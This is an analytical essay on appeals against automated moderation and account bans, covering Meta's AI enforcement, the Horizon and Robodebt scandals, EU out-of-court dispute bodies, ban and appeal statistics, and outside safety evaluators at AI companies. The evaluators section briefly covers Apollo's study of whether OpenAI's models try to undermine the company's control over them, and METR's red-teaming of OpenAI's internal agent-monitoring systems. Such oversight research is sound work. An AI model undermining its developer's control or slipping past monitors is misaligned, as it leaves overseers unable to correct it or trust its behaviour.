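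Meta has made the fullest public case for giving moderation to AI. In March 2026, it announced that it would gradually move enforcement to more advanced systems and rely less on outside contractors (Meta, 2026). It reported that the systems cover the languages of 98% of people online, whereas it previously covered about 80 languages. In an early test, they caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes.

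A model has some advantages over human moderators in an appeal. A user who writes in a language that few moderators read may get a better hearing from a model. A model can read an entire account history in seconds, and it doesn't get tired or upset at the end of a shift. It will usually treat two identical cases alike, whereas two moderators may not. The Oversight Board wants companies to use advances in AI to review appeals more thoroughly, as long as the reviews take account of what users write.

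Meta's spokesman Daniel Roberts made the more general claim in July that the new tools find 10% more violations than the company's human staff and make 13% fewer mistakes (Constantin, 2026, *Meta’s AI is deleting accounts*). If so, replacing staff with the tools for first decisions would catch more violations and leave fewer wrongful bans to appeal against.

Tools that make fewer errors than staff may still be worse at hearing appeals. Suppose staff are wrong about 10% of cases, independently of the tools, and the tools are wrong about 8.7%, which is 13% fewer. Staff would correct 900 of 1,000 wrongful bans. A tool whose errors were independent of those of the tool that imposed the bans would correct 913. But by the formula, that advantage disappears once the correlation between the two tools' errors passes about 0.014, and the leading models in the test by Hossain and colleagues had a correlation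 40 times as high. At that correlation, the tool would correct only about 400.

Staff aren't fully independent of the tools either. They apply the same written rules, and Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says the company compares each system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers before using it. A mistake the system shares with those reviewers would count as correct in that test. This overlap narrows the gap between 400 and 900, but would have to be very large to close it.

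The measurements themselves may come to depend on similar models. Meta is starting to use AI to estimate how common forbidden content is on its platforms. If the model that measures forbidden content misses the same posts as the model that removes it, the published figures will understate how common that content is. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, models acting as judges overrated less accurate models because they marked shared mistakes as correct.

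### The accounts Meta restored

In July 2026, the New York Times reported on Meta users who said AI had banned them and then rejected their appeals. Camille Hanson and her husband, who live in Portugal, taught English through Facebook and Instagram accounts with nearly a million followers. In March, Meta told her she had broken its rules on fraud and deception. She appealed, and a week later she got a message that she had lost and could not ask for another review. After the newspaper asked about the case, Meta restored the account and apologised.

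Constantin also reports that more than 60,000 people had signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and to have people review appeals. Meta had laid off thousands of employees, including some who did this work.

Roberts replied that Meta's older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper had raised. This is a fair answer to anyone who cites the five cases as evidence that the new AI is worse than people. The cases also can't establish an error rate, because journalists chose them. 凤凰网科技's *AI误删账号、人工客服缺位* (2026), a Chinese summary of the newspaper's report, adds that Meta admitted wrongly banning only two of the five, including Hanson's. Meta considered one ban valid and said hackers had taken over the other two accounts.

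But the reply covers only the bans, not the appeals. An older tool made a mistake about Hanson, and the person or system that heard her appeal repeated it. If a newer, more accurate system heard the appeal, it made the same error as the older one. If the older tool heard it, the appeal only repeated the same check. If a person heard it, they either deferred to the tool or made the same mistake independently. Meta found the error once a newspaper gave it a reason to look properly, so the company had access to the evidence needed to clear her.

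Meta's March policy page says that expert teams make "the final decision on appeals of account disablement". Its announcement that month was vaguer and gave people "a key role". Neither fits easily with what some users describe. *Canadian says Meta won't let her talk to a human* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that Jasmine Ault of Toronto lost a 20-year-old Facebook account in September and could reach only chatbots. *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (SmarterArticles, 2026), citing CBC News, reports that Meta closed her appeal within minutes. That speed suggests that any expert who decided the appeal spent very little time on it, though it doesn't prove that software made the decision, since a person can also refuse an appeal in a few minutes. Meta could settle this by telling each user whether a person decided their appeal.

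One of the hacked accounts belonged to JuneteenthNY, a group that commemorates the end of slavery in the United States. Meta had banned the accounts of the group's head, Athenia Rodney, over alleged child exploitation material. Shortly before the ban, the company had warned her of suspicious logins from Seattle and Singapore, although she lived in Atlanta. Meta maintains that the ban was correct because the hackers had broken its child safety rules, but it gave the account back.

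More accurate classification of the posts wouldn't have helped Rodney, since the posts did break the rules. She needed a reviewer who would consider the logins, and a machine might do that very well. One of Meta's examples of its new AI is a system that recognises a stolen account from a new location, a changed password and an edited profile, each of which looks harmless to a human reviewer on its own. Even the model that imposed the ban might have reversed it if someone had given it the login records and asked who wrote the posts.

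### When a different model is good enough

A different model can adequately review minor decisions. In the earlier cost example, a cheap second classifier was worth using on hidden comments if it corrected 40% of the errors, and by the figures above, a second leading model would correct about that share. The other 60% of wrongly hidden comments would stay hidden, which is a small loss.

For a closed account, the company should first measure the repeat rate. It needs a set of bans it knows were wrong, either because reviewers who saw neither model's verdict found them wrong or because later facts, such as a confirmed hack, proved it. If the company runs the second model on 200 of these bans and the model upholds 60, the repeat rate is 30%, give or take about 6 percentage points. At Facebook's rate of roughly one mistake in 11 removals, finding 200 errors would mean checking about 2,200 decisions,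 a small job for a large platform. Hossain and colleagues also recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find shared mistakes. The company would have to repeat the test whenever it changed either model. It would also have to run the second model on correct bans, to avoid choosing one that overturns bans almost at random.

The second model must also be able to change its answer because of what the user says. The company can test this too, by taking wrongful bans that the second model upheld, adding the true fact that clears each user, and counting how many bans the model then reverses. The second model should not see the first model's score, for the same reason that a human reviewer shouldn't.

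Even a model that passes these tests will leave some innocent people banned, so the safest arrangement is to let it grant an appeal but not refuse one. In the earlier example, 300 of 1,000 appealed closures were wrong. A person who corrects 80% of errors and wrongly reverses 5% of correct decisions leaves 60 people wrongly banned and restores 35 accounts that should have stayed closed. Suppose a second model reviews the appeals first, correcting 40% of the errors and wrongly reversing 3.5% of the correct decisions, and the person then hears the other 855. At the same rates for the person, only 36 people stay wrongly banned, but about 58 accounts are restored that should have stayed closed. The person would probably correct fewer than 80% of the remaining errors, since the model has already handled the easier cases.

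The arrangement hardly changes the total number of mistakes. It replaces about 24 wrongful bans with 23 wrongful restorations, so it makes sense only where a wrongful ban does at least as much harm as a wrongful restoration. That is plausible for a suspected spammer or an English teacher accused of fraud, but not for an account that Meta has closed over credible threats to kill a journalist. In such a case, a person should approve a reversal as well as a refusal. A person should also approve both wherever attackers have a strong reason to learn what kind of appeal the automated system grants.

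## Who holds the evidence and whether a ruling binds

Courts depend on other people to supply the evidence and carry out their rulings, even though they ought to be very independent reviewers of a company's classifier, since they earn nothing from it and share none of its training data. If the organisation that runs the disputed system controls the evidence, or can carry on as before after it loses, the person appealing still depends on that organisation.

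Two scandals over fairly simple public-sector software show how this happens. In Britain, the courts lacked the evidence they needed, and in Australia, a tribunal ruled correctly but its decision changed very little.

### The Post Office's records

In 1999 the British Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most branches, and the Post Office made them pay when Horizon showed a shortfall. Some of the shortfalls came from faults in the software. Between 1999 and 2015 more than 900 people were convicted of offences such as theft and false accounting in cases linked to Horizon. The Post Office brought about 700 of these prosecutions itself, since English law allows private prosecutions.

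An accused subpostmaster relied on the accusers for both help and evidence. The Post Office ran one helpline and Fujitsu ran another for technical faults, and helpline staff told many callers that nobody else had their problem. Fujitsu kept the detailed transaction logs and the records of known faults, and the Post Office decided which logs to request. Post Office investigators built the case, and Fujitsu's engineers testified that the system worked. Fujitsu staff could also change a branch's records remotely, which the Post Office denied for years.

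Lee Castleton, who ran a Post Office branch in Yorkshire, rang the helplines 91 times about shortfalls he couldn't explain. The Post Office sued him for about £26,000. He couldn't afford a lawyer, and because he had signed the branch's accounts, he had to prove them wrong. In 2007 a High Court judge found it inescapable that Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, had been working properly in all material respects. Castleton had to pay £321,000 in costs and went bankrupt. The judge had no connection with the Post Office, and his conclusion was not absurd given the evidence in front of him.

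The law of evidence made this worse. Until 2000, anyone who relied on a computer record in an English criminal court had to show that the computer was working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, thought this test was hard to meet for complex systems and missed the main causes of error, and Parliament repealed it. Courts went back to presuming that a machine was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't. The accused therefore needed evidence of faults, which Fujitsu held. When Seema Misra stood trial in 2010, her lawyers argued that they hadn't received enough of Horizon's data for a fair trial. The judge let the trial go ahead, and she went to prison while pregnant.

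The High Court reached the opposite conclusion about Horizon in December 2019. The judge had much better evidence than the one who had ruled against Castleton, but was no more independent. The 555 claimants had outside funding for their case and had obtained Fujitsu's log of known errors despite the Post Office's resistance. The judge found that the original version of Horizon was not remotely robust and that its faults had caused shortfalls in branch accounts. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions in 2024.

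The public inquiry into the scandal published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. It found that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the original Horizon system could make errors, while the organisation maintained the fiction that the system's data was always accurate. It also found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal.

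The presumption still applied after the scandal, and in January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change it. Simply restoring the old test would burden prosecutors, who would have to prove that every phone and breathalyser was reliable. *Recommendations for the Probity of Computer Evidence* (2021), by the barrister Paul Marshall and a group of lawyers and computer scientists, proposes a less burdensome arrangement. Whoever relies on a system would first disclose its known faults and how they manage them, which might have been enough to end Castleton's case. They would have to prove that the system was reliable only if that disclosure raised doubts.

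In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) looked for the same pattern in 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions, mostly on work, credit, housing and benefits. Among the 120 cases that had ended, claimants won 101 of the 109 in which they got at least some evidence of how the system behaved, and 1 of the 11 in which they got none.

Evidence probably has a much smaller effect than that gap suggests. Strong cases attract lawyers who know how to get documents, and more than half of the cases without evidence were still open. Stewart also coded every case alone, and in borderline ones counted claimants as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim about the system, which is easier for people with a good case. Stewart accepts that the figures can't show what evidence would have done for those who lacked it.

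Stewart proposes letting people test the system by changing the inputs and seeing whether the decision changes. This would help the student whose honest essay a program flagged, because she could submit essays she wrote before AI writing tools existed. It would have helped Castleton much less, because Horizon's faults were intermittent and he needed the logs.

### Robodebt

From 2015 Australia's welfare agency used a scheme, later known as Robodebt, to find people it had overpaid. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office held only annual figures. The scheme divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income for each fortnight.

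Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income while she claimed benefits for the other half. Her annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so she would appear to have hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights she was on benefits. The agency expected people in her position to disprove the debt, often with payslips several years old. It had previously asked employers for such records itself.

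Some people appealed their debts to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which was independent of the agency. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that an average could not prove a debt and that the agency had to prove it. He made several more similar rulings that year. The agency didn't appeal and kept sending out debts based on averages.

Carney's rulings bound the agency, but only in the cases he heard. The tribunal's lower tier didn't normally publish rulings about benefits, so the next person with the same kind of debt couldn't read them. An appeal would have gone to the upper tier, which published its decisions.

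The agency could also end a court case by dropping the individual debt. After Madeleine Masterton sued in 2019, the agency recalculated her debt as zero, which left the court with little to decide. The government did not concede in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaging was unlawful until November 2019, in a case brought by Deanna Amato. By the time the scheme collapsed, the agency had demanded about A$1.76 billion from more than 400,000 people.

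A ruling that gets one person her money or her account back corrects the system only if the organisation also stops making the same mistake with everyone else. An organisation that wants to keep a faulty system running can accept losing a few cases, and may even prefer to lose them quietly. In the 1980s, the American agency that had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits obeyed appeal courts in the cases they decided but openly refused to apply some of their rulings to other claimants, a policy known as nonacquiescence.

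One tribunal member shouldn't be able to shut down a national scheme after hearing one person's case, and other members might disagree. But an agency that thinks a ruling is wrong can appeal. Requiring it either to appeal or to apply the ruling to everyone in the same position would leave the final word with a higher court and stop the agency from accepting a loss in one case while treating everyone else as before. The royal commission into Robodebt asked for less in 2023. It recommended that the government publish significant lower-tier rulings and that the responsible department have a system for noticing them.

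### Rulings that platforms can ignore

Article 21 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets users take a moderation decision they disagree with to any out-of-court body certified to handle such disputes, but it expressly denies these bodies the power to impose a binding settlement. A national regulator certifies each body after checking its expertise and independence. The platform has to engage with the body in good faith and pay its fees, while users pay little or nothing. The body normally has 90 days to decide, and the user can still go to court.

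In *What We Can Learn from the First Digital Services Act Out-of-Court Dispute* (Jahangir, 2025), University of Amsterdam researcher Paddy Leerssen says that most of these disputes are worth too little to take to court. An Article 21 body provides the only outside review most users will ever get.

Appeals Centre Europe, a non-profit body in Dublin that decides disputes between users and platforms, started with a one-time grant from the trust behind Meta's Oversight Board. It now charges platforms a fee for each decision. Platforms could object that this gives it a reason to favour users, who choose the body and so bring in the fees, although platforms owe the fee whoever wins.

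Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report*, which covers November 2024 to August 2025, counts 9,822 disputes, of which 3,337 were eligible. By the end of August the Centre had decided 1,565:

| Result | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| For the user by default, because the platform didn't supply the content | 52% | 814 |
| For the user, after the Centre reviewed the content | 25% | 391 |
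| For the platform, after the Centre reviewed the content | 23% | 360 |

The Centre correctly reports that it overturned the platforms in 77% of its decisions. That figure includes default decisions, which it made without seeing the content, so they are not evidence of whether the platform was right. When the Centre saw the content, it overturned the platforms about 52% of the time.

The Centre rules against a platform if it has asked the platform for the content and not received it within 30 days. This rule counts silence against the party that has the evidence, whereas Michigan treated an unemployed person's silence as grounds for a finding of fraud. If English courts had applied the Centre's rule to missing Horizon logs, the Post Office would have lost many cases.

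Thomas Hughes, the Centre's chief executive, told Jahangir that platforms sometimes can't find the content and sometimes refuse to supply it, for instance because they think the dispute isn't eligible. YouTube has said the Centre's privacy safeguards were inadequate. Hughes called this disingenuous, and said Meta, TikTok and Pinterest had signed data agreements in far less time than the year that talks with YouTube had already taken. Privacy is a fair concern if a file contains other people's messages, but a weaker one if the file is a user's own public video and that user has asked for the review.

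Missing evidence is the biggest problem in disputes over suspended accounts. Appeals Centre Europe began accepting these disputes in June 2025, and by August it had found for the user in more than 90% of those it decided. In many of these cases the platform couldn't find the moderation action behind the suspension, so the high rate mostly reflects missing records.

Courthouse News' *Big Tech's moderation mistakes are piling up in Europe's appeals system* shows that the numbers grew quickly in the Centre's next report, which covers April 2025 to March 2026 and overlaps with the first. More than 14,000 users asked the Centre to review a suspension or restriction, and it received enough evidence to fully assess fewer than 150 of these cases. Only a little over 5,000 of the disputes were eligible, so this comparison makes the platforms look slightly worse than they were, but the Centre still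 fully assessed fewer than 3% of the eligible ones. It issued more than 7,000 default decisions, which must include disputes about posts as well as accounts.

Hughes told Courthouse News that platforms often blame "operational limitations". That may be partly true, because a removed post is a single item that a platform can send, while a suspension may rest on a pattern of logins or several old posts, as it did for Noah, the developer whose Google account looked like one of a group. But a platform that can't find the grounds for a suspension months later can't review it properly either. The platform could save the evidence in one file on the day it closes the account.

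Platforms follow some of the rulings. TikTok restored a Romanian user's account after the Centre found that the video behind the suspension hadn't attacked anyone. Facebook restored a group in Cyprus that it had suspended under its rules on restricted goods, after the Centre found that an exception for discussing the medical merits of prescription drugs applied. But several of 20 racist comments about Black footballers stayed up even after the Centre found that all 20 broke Meta's rules.

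Missing evidence and non-binding decisions make each other worse. If a default decision restored the account, the platform would have a good reason to look for the file. But the decision is only a recommendation, so a platform can withhold the file, lose the dispute, and keep the ban in place.

Making every default decision binding would go too far. If 30% of 5,000 disputed suspensions were wrong, as in the earlier invented example, binding defaults would restore the accounts of 1,500 innocent people and 3,500 people who had broken the rules. Some of the rule-breakers would be scammers, who would learn to file disputes that platforms find hard to document. A better rule might give the platform a final warning and two more weeks, then make the default binding unless the platform shows a specific danger, such as a threat of violence. Most platforms would find their files rather than let 3,500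 rule-breakers back in.

The act provides a second way for rulings to lead to changes in the system. Platforms must publish how often they carry out the decisions of out-of-court bodies, and regulators can investigate a platform that doesn't engage in good faith. Hughes describes the Centre's data as a heat map that shows regulators where to look for wider failures. He told Courthouse News that regulators must decide when a pattern of mistakes becomes a breach of the law. Nobody in Australia used the Robodebt rulings this way, so this is an improvement, although it depends on regulators acting.

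### Outside evaluators at AI companies

AI companies have begun to let outside evaluators check their safety claims. These evaluators face the same two problems as bodies that hear users' appeals. The company holds nearly all the evidence, and it decides what to do about a finding.

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had started giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some is commercially sensitive or useful to criminals, so it wants outsiders to see the evidence and report their conclusions. A month later OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

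The terms differ considerably. Сизов (2026) sets out Anthropic's in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, Transluce gives its own in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Apollo's in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce and Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
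| Access | Internal tools, roughly as Anthropic's own risk teams have | Selected models and records; OpenAI decides on Transluce's requests for more |
| Staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information | Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| Redaction | Narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture | Confidential or non-public information, though in Apollo's case not just because a finding is unfavourable |
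| Publication | No veto for Anthropic | Evaluators write their own reports, but Transluce can't publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Comment on redactions | METR may say whether it thinks they are justified | Evaluators may say how redactions affected their conclusions |

OpenAI can also ask evaluators to delay publication. A short delay is reasonable when a report describes a security hole that the company hasn't fixed yet. It does more harm when the report concerns a model the company is about to release.

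Anthropic's terms are clearly better on access, but redaction has already proved a serious limit. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which is much broader than the narrow categories it had announced in October. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose the fact that material had been redacted.

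Readers of that report are a little like a loan applicant who learns her score but can't check it. They have METR's word that the evidence supports the conclusions, which is much better than having only Anthropic's. The redactions may have been justified, since a detailed account of how to speed up AI research could make the risk worse, but nobody outside the two organisations can tell.

How much a redaction matters depends on the subject. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on the danger from AI agents that four large developers use internally, says that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

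Evaluators can influence a company without having power over it. In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found the evidence inadequate, partly because Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". It agreed with the conclusion only because of other evidence, and expected Anthropic to revise the report. METR also tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) reports that when testing began, OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, which train models by trial and error. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models.

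In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had crossed an early warning threshold the company had set for itself. METR can publish that view but can't make Anthropic act on it if the company disagrees.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued in September, before Anthropic published its terms, that the company can take away any authority METR has. Gyges also points to close social ties between METR's staff and employees of AI companies, which METR discloses, and thinks an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Gyges is right that this comparison fails on authority, because METR is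 there at Anthropic's invitation, while a bank can't ask its examiners to leave and their regulator can order it to change.

But Gyges goes too far in concluding that METR can't be a meaningful check. An evaluator that can publish an unfavourable finding without the company's permission gives customers, journalists and legislators information they can act on. Anthropic could end the arrangement, but it would have to do so in public.

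Transluce's agreement with OpenAI lets OpenAI redact the public report, but the complete version goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redaction to that committee. People with authority over the company will therefore see any evidence withheld from the public. But the committee is part of the organisation under assessment, so this works only if its members are willing to confront management.

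The weakness of OpenAI's pilots is the limited access they give assessors. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like" access, but Transluce says its six-week pilot doesn't provide it. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

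OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was sharing some of its most sensitive tools and models.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the company's control over them. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by December Apollo considered the limits too narrow for a credible embedded assessment, and that its head of research said OpenAI had treated the task as covering "one part of one model's training". Apollo could say this publicly because it had insisted on the right to describe the conditions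 of its work. That right doesn't supply missing evidence, but it stops a company from presenting a narrow check as thorough.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Employees can see problems that a visitor would never think to ask about, so one way around a company's control of the record is for them to escalate those problems, but this works only if they can do so safely.

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, October 2026) reports both sides' accounts. OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

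The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

OpenAI has good reason to enforce confidentiality. Its employees handle material that a rival or a hostile government would pay a great deal for, and a company that couldn't punish careless handling would have less reason to let evaluators in. Working on safety also doesn't excuse a researcher who leaks customer data. But an employer that wanted to punish an unwelcome disclosure would probably also call it a breach of confidentiality, so that label alone doesn't show whether the punishment is justified.

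OpenAI ran the investigation and holds its results, along with most of the facts that would settle the dispute. Those facts include whether its policies clearly forbade what the three researchers did, and whether other employees who shared similar information for ordinary business reasons kept their jobs. The researchers can't publish the messages in question to defend themselves without inviting the same accusation again. Someone outside management would have to read the file, and the board's Safety and Security Committee could at least do that and publish its conclusion.

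California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect in January 2026, gives such employees some protection. It bars large AI developers from retaliating against safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. It doesn't list outside evaluators among those recipients. A researcher who takes the same concern to METR may therefore be less protected than one who takes it to the government, even if the company has invited METR to work in the same building.

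An OpenAI employee who isn't on the approved list and wants to tell Apollo about a problem now has to expect that the company will find out. Only a few weeks earlier, OpenAI fired three of their colleagues in a dispute that involved contact with an evaluator. Even if all three dismissals were justified, some people will say nothing. OpenAI could reduce this risk by letting any employee speak to an assessor in confidence about safety, while still banning them from sharing things like model weights and customer data. It could still review what the assessor wanted to publish, but it wouldn't need to know who had spoken.

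## What appeal figures show about error

The number of successful appeals doesn't show how accurate a company's decisions are, though outsiders tend to judge by it because they can rarely inspect the decisions themselves. Doing so mixes up three quantities. The appeal rate is the share of decisions that people appeal. The overturn rate is the share of decided appeals in which the company reverses its decision in whole or part. The error rate is the share of all decisions that were wrong, including those nobody disputed. A company can count appeals and reversals from its own records, but it can't learn the error rate without checking decisions that nobody appealed.

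### Anthropic's 11.4 million bans

Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. Users therefore appealed 3.5% of the bans, 10.6% of the appeals succeeded, and Anthropic reversed 0.37% of all bans.

If nine in ten of the people who appealed had broken the rules, a perfect reviewer would have turned down nine in ten. A high rejection rate therefore doesn't show that appeals are almost useless, or that Anthropic would rather ban ten thousand people by mistake than miss one offender, as a Chinese article on these figures concludes (新智元, *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案*, 2026).

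If all 42,000 reversals were right, at least 0.37% of Anthropic's 11.4 million bans were mistakes, but the totals set no useful upper limit. A critic could apply the 10.6% reversal rate for appeals to every ban and estimate 1.2 million mistakes, which assumes that people who appeal are typical of everyone Anthropic bans. A defender could argue that more than 99.6% of bans were right because Anthropic reversed only 0.37%, which assumes that it correctly banned all 11 million people who didn't appeal and everyone who appealed and lost.

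### Who appeals, and who reviews

An innocent person has more reason to appeal than a spammer who can open another account in a minute. But she may never see the notice, or may have lost the password she needs to reach the form, while a fraud ring can send appeals by the thousand. Suppose wrongly banned people are $k$ times as likely to appeal as rightly banned ones. If $q$ is the share of appealed bans that were wrong and $e$ is the error rate across all bans, then

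$$\frac{e}{1-e} = \frac{1}{k}\cdot\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

If Anthropic's reviewers never made a mistake, $q$ would equal the overturn rate of 10.6%, and the error rate would depend entirely on $k$:

| Wrongly banned people are... | Wrongful bans | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| half as likely to appeal | 2.2 million | 19% |
| equally likely | 1.2 million | 10.6% |
| 5 times as likely | 260,000 | 2.3% |
| 32 times as likely (all of them appeal) | 42,000 | 0.37% |

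Anthropic's published totals fit every row.

But reviewers make mistakes. If they correct a share $s$ of the wrongful bans they see and wrongly reverse a share $w$ of the correct ones, the overturn rate is $qs + (1-q)w$. Suppose they correct only 40% of wrongful bans and never reverse a correct one. Then 105,000 of the appeals came from wrongly banned people, and with $k$ at 5, the estimated number of wrongful bans rises from 260,000 to about 760,000. Reversing correct bans, on the other hand, raises the overturn rate. The hypothetical reviewer from the earlier examples, who wrongly reverses 5% of correct decisions, would overturn 19,900 of 398,000 appeals even if Anthropic had never banned an innocent person.

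Also, some reversals don't correct an error. A user banned for opening an account in an unsupported country may be reinstated because they have since moved to a supported one. Meta restored Athenia Rodney's hacked account but maintained that the ban was correct. An overturn rate counts both original decisions as mistakes.

How companies count appeals can also distort the overturn rate. Anthropic publishes the number of appeals it received, not the number it decided, and warns on its appeals page that replies are taking longer than usual. If it had decided only 300,000 of the 398,000 appeals by the end of June, the overturn rate would be 14%. Automattic, which owns the blogging site Tumblr, reports approving 42% of users' appeals, but a tenth of the appeals it counted were repeats. Without those, it approved 47%.

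A single mistake can also produce many bans. In April 2026, Anthropic suspended more than 60 accounts at Belo, an Argentine financial technology firm (OECD, *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations*, 2026). It later restored them, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* reports that the only apparent explanation was a false positive. If the firm sent one appeal for everyone, Anthropic might count one reversal or one for each account, and it doesn't publish which method it uses.

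### Why the overturn rate tripled

The published series begins in the second half of 2024, for which Anthropic (2025) counted 1.1 million bans.

| | Bans | Appeals | Overturned | Appeal rate | Overturn rate | Share of bans reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–Dec 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| Jan–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% | 0.14% |
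| July–Dec 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| Jan–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |

Between the last two periods, bans and appeals both grew almost eightfold, while reversals grew about 25-fold. More bans don't necessarily raise the overturn rate. TikTok (2025) reported that appeals grew where enforcement grew, but that success rates stayed broadly stable.

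Anthropic's bans may have become less accurate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports that the company told investors in October that tighter restrictions on customers who break its rules could slow its growth. Those customers brought in an estimated 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. A company that enforces its rules more strictly will usually ban more borderline users, some of whom will be innocent.

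The mix of bans may also have changed. For early 2025, Anthropic (2025) named only its Usage Policy as a ground for banning people. For late 2025, Anthropic (2026) added its terms of service and its policy on supported regions. The wider list can't explain the jump by itself, because the overturn rate was still 3.3% in late 2025. But Anthropic may have used the added grounds much more in 2026. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* also lists use by people under 18 as a reason for a ban, and in June SQ Magazine reported that the company could now ask existing users to prove their age. An adult wrongly flagged as a minor can win an appeal with one document. If a fifth of the appeals in 2026 were of this kind and 40% of them succeeded, the overall rate would reach 10.6% even if only 3.3% of the other appeals succeeded.

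Anthropic's reviewers may instead have become more careful or more lenient, or they may have found a fault and reversed thousands of bans at once. The 60 accounts in the Belo case are only 0.14% of the reversals, too few to explain the increase, but a larger fault of the same kind could explain a good part of it.

Anthropic could narrow down why the overall overturn rate tripled by publishing the number of appeals and reversals for each ground for a ban. If only the mix of bans changed, the overturn rate for Usage Policy bans would still be near 3%. If that rate also tripled, either more bans were mistaken or the reviewers changed. Anthropic could find out which by having its current reviewers decide a batch of 2025 appeals again.

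### Forty-five million complaints in Europe

Under the DSA, the largest platforms publish figures on their EU complaints every six months. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* compiles their reports for July to December 2025. Platforms gave an outcome for about 45.3 million internal complaints and wholly or partly reversed the original decision in 39.1% of them.

| Service | Complaints | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
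| SHEIN | 0.5 million | 93.5% |
| Google Shopping | 2.3 million | 90.3% |
| Amazon | 0.4 million | 67.1% |
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
| Snapchat | 0.1 million | 11.8% |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6% |
| Google Search | 17.8 million | Not reported |

These totals are one analyst's work and need some care. The services listed with outcomes account for 41.2 million complaints, leaving 4.1 million that the compilation doesn't attribute to any service. Its overall reversal rate of 39% is still plausible next to the official figure. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) puts reversals at 30% of 165 million appealed decisions since the law began to apply. The treatment of missing outcomes could explain part of the gap, since counting Google Search's complaints as unsuccessful would lower the compilation's rate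 to 28%.

The platforms published their reports for the first half of 2026 in August. The European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* links to each service's report but doesn't total the figures. *Apple pulled App Store ads that had served 12.3 million impressions* (Rijo, 2026) describes figures Apple released that month, including 8 reversals from 370 account appeals, or about 2%.

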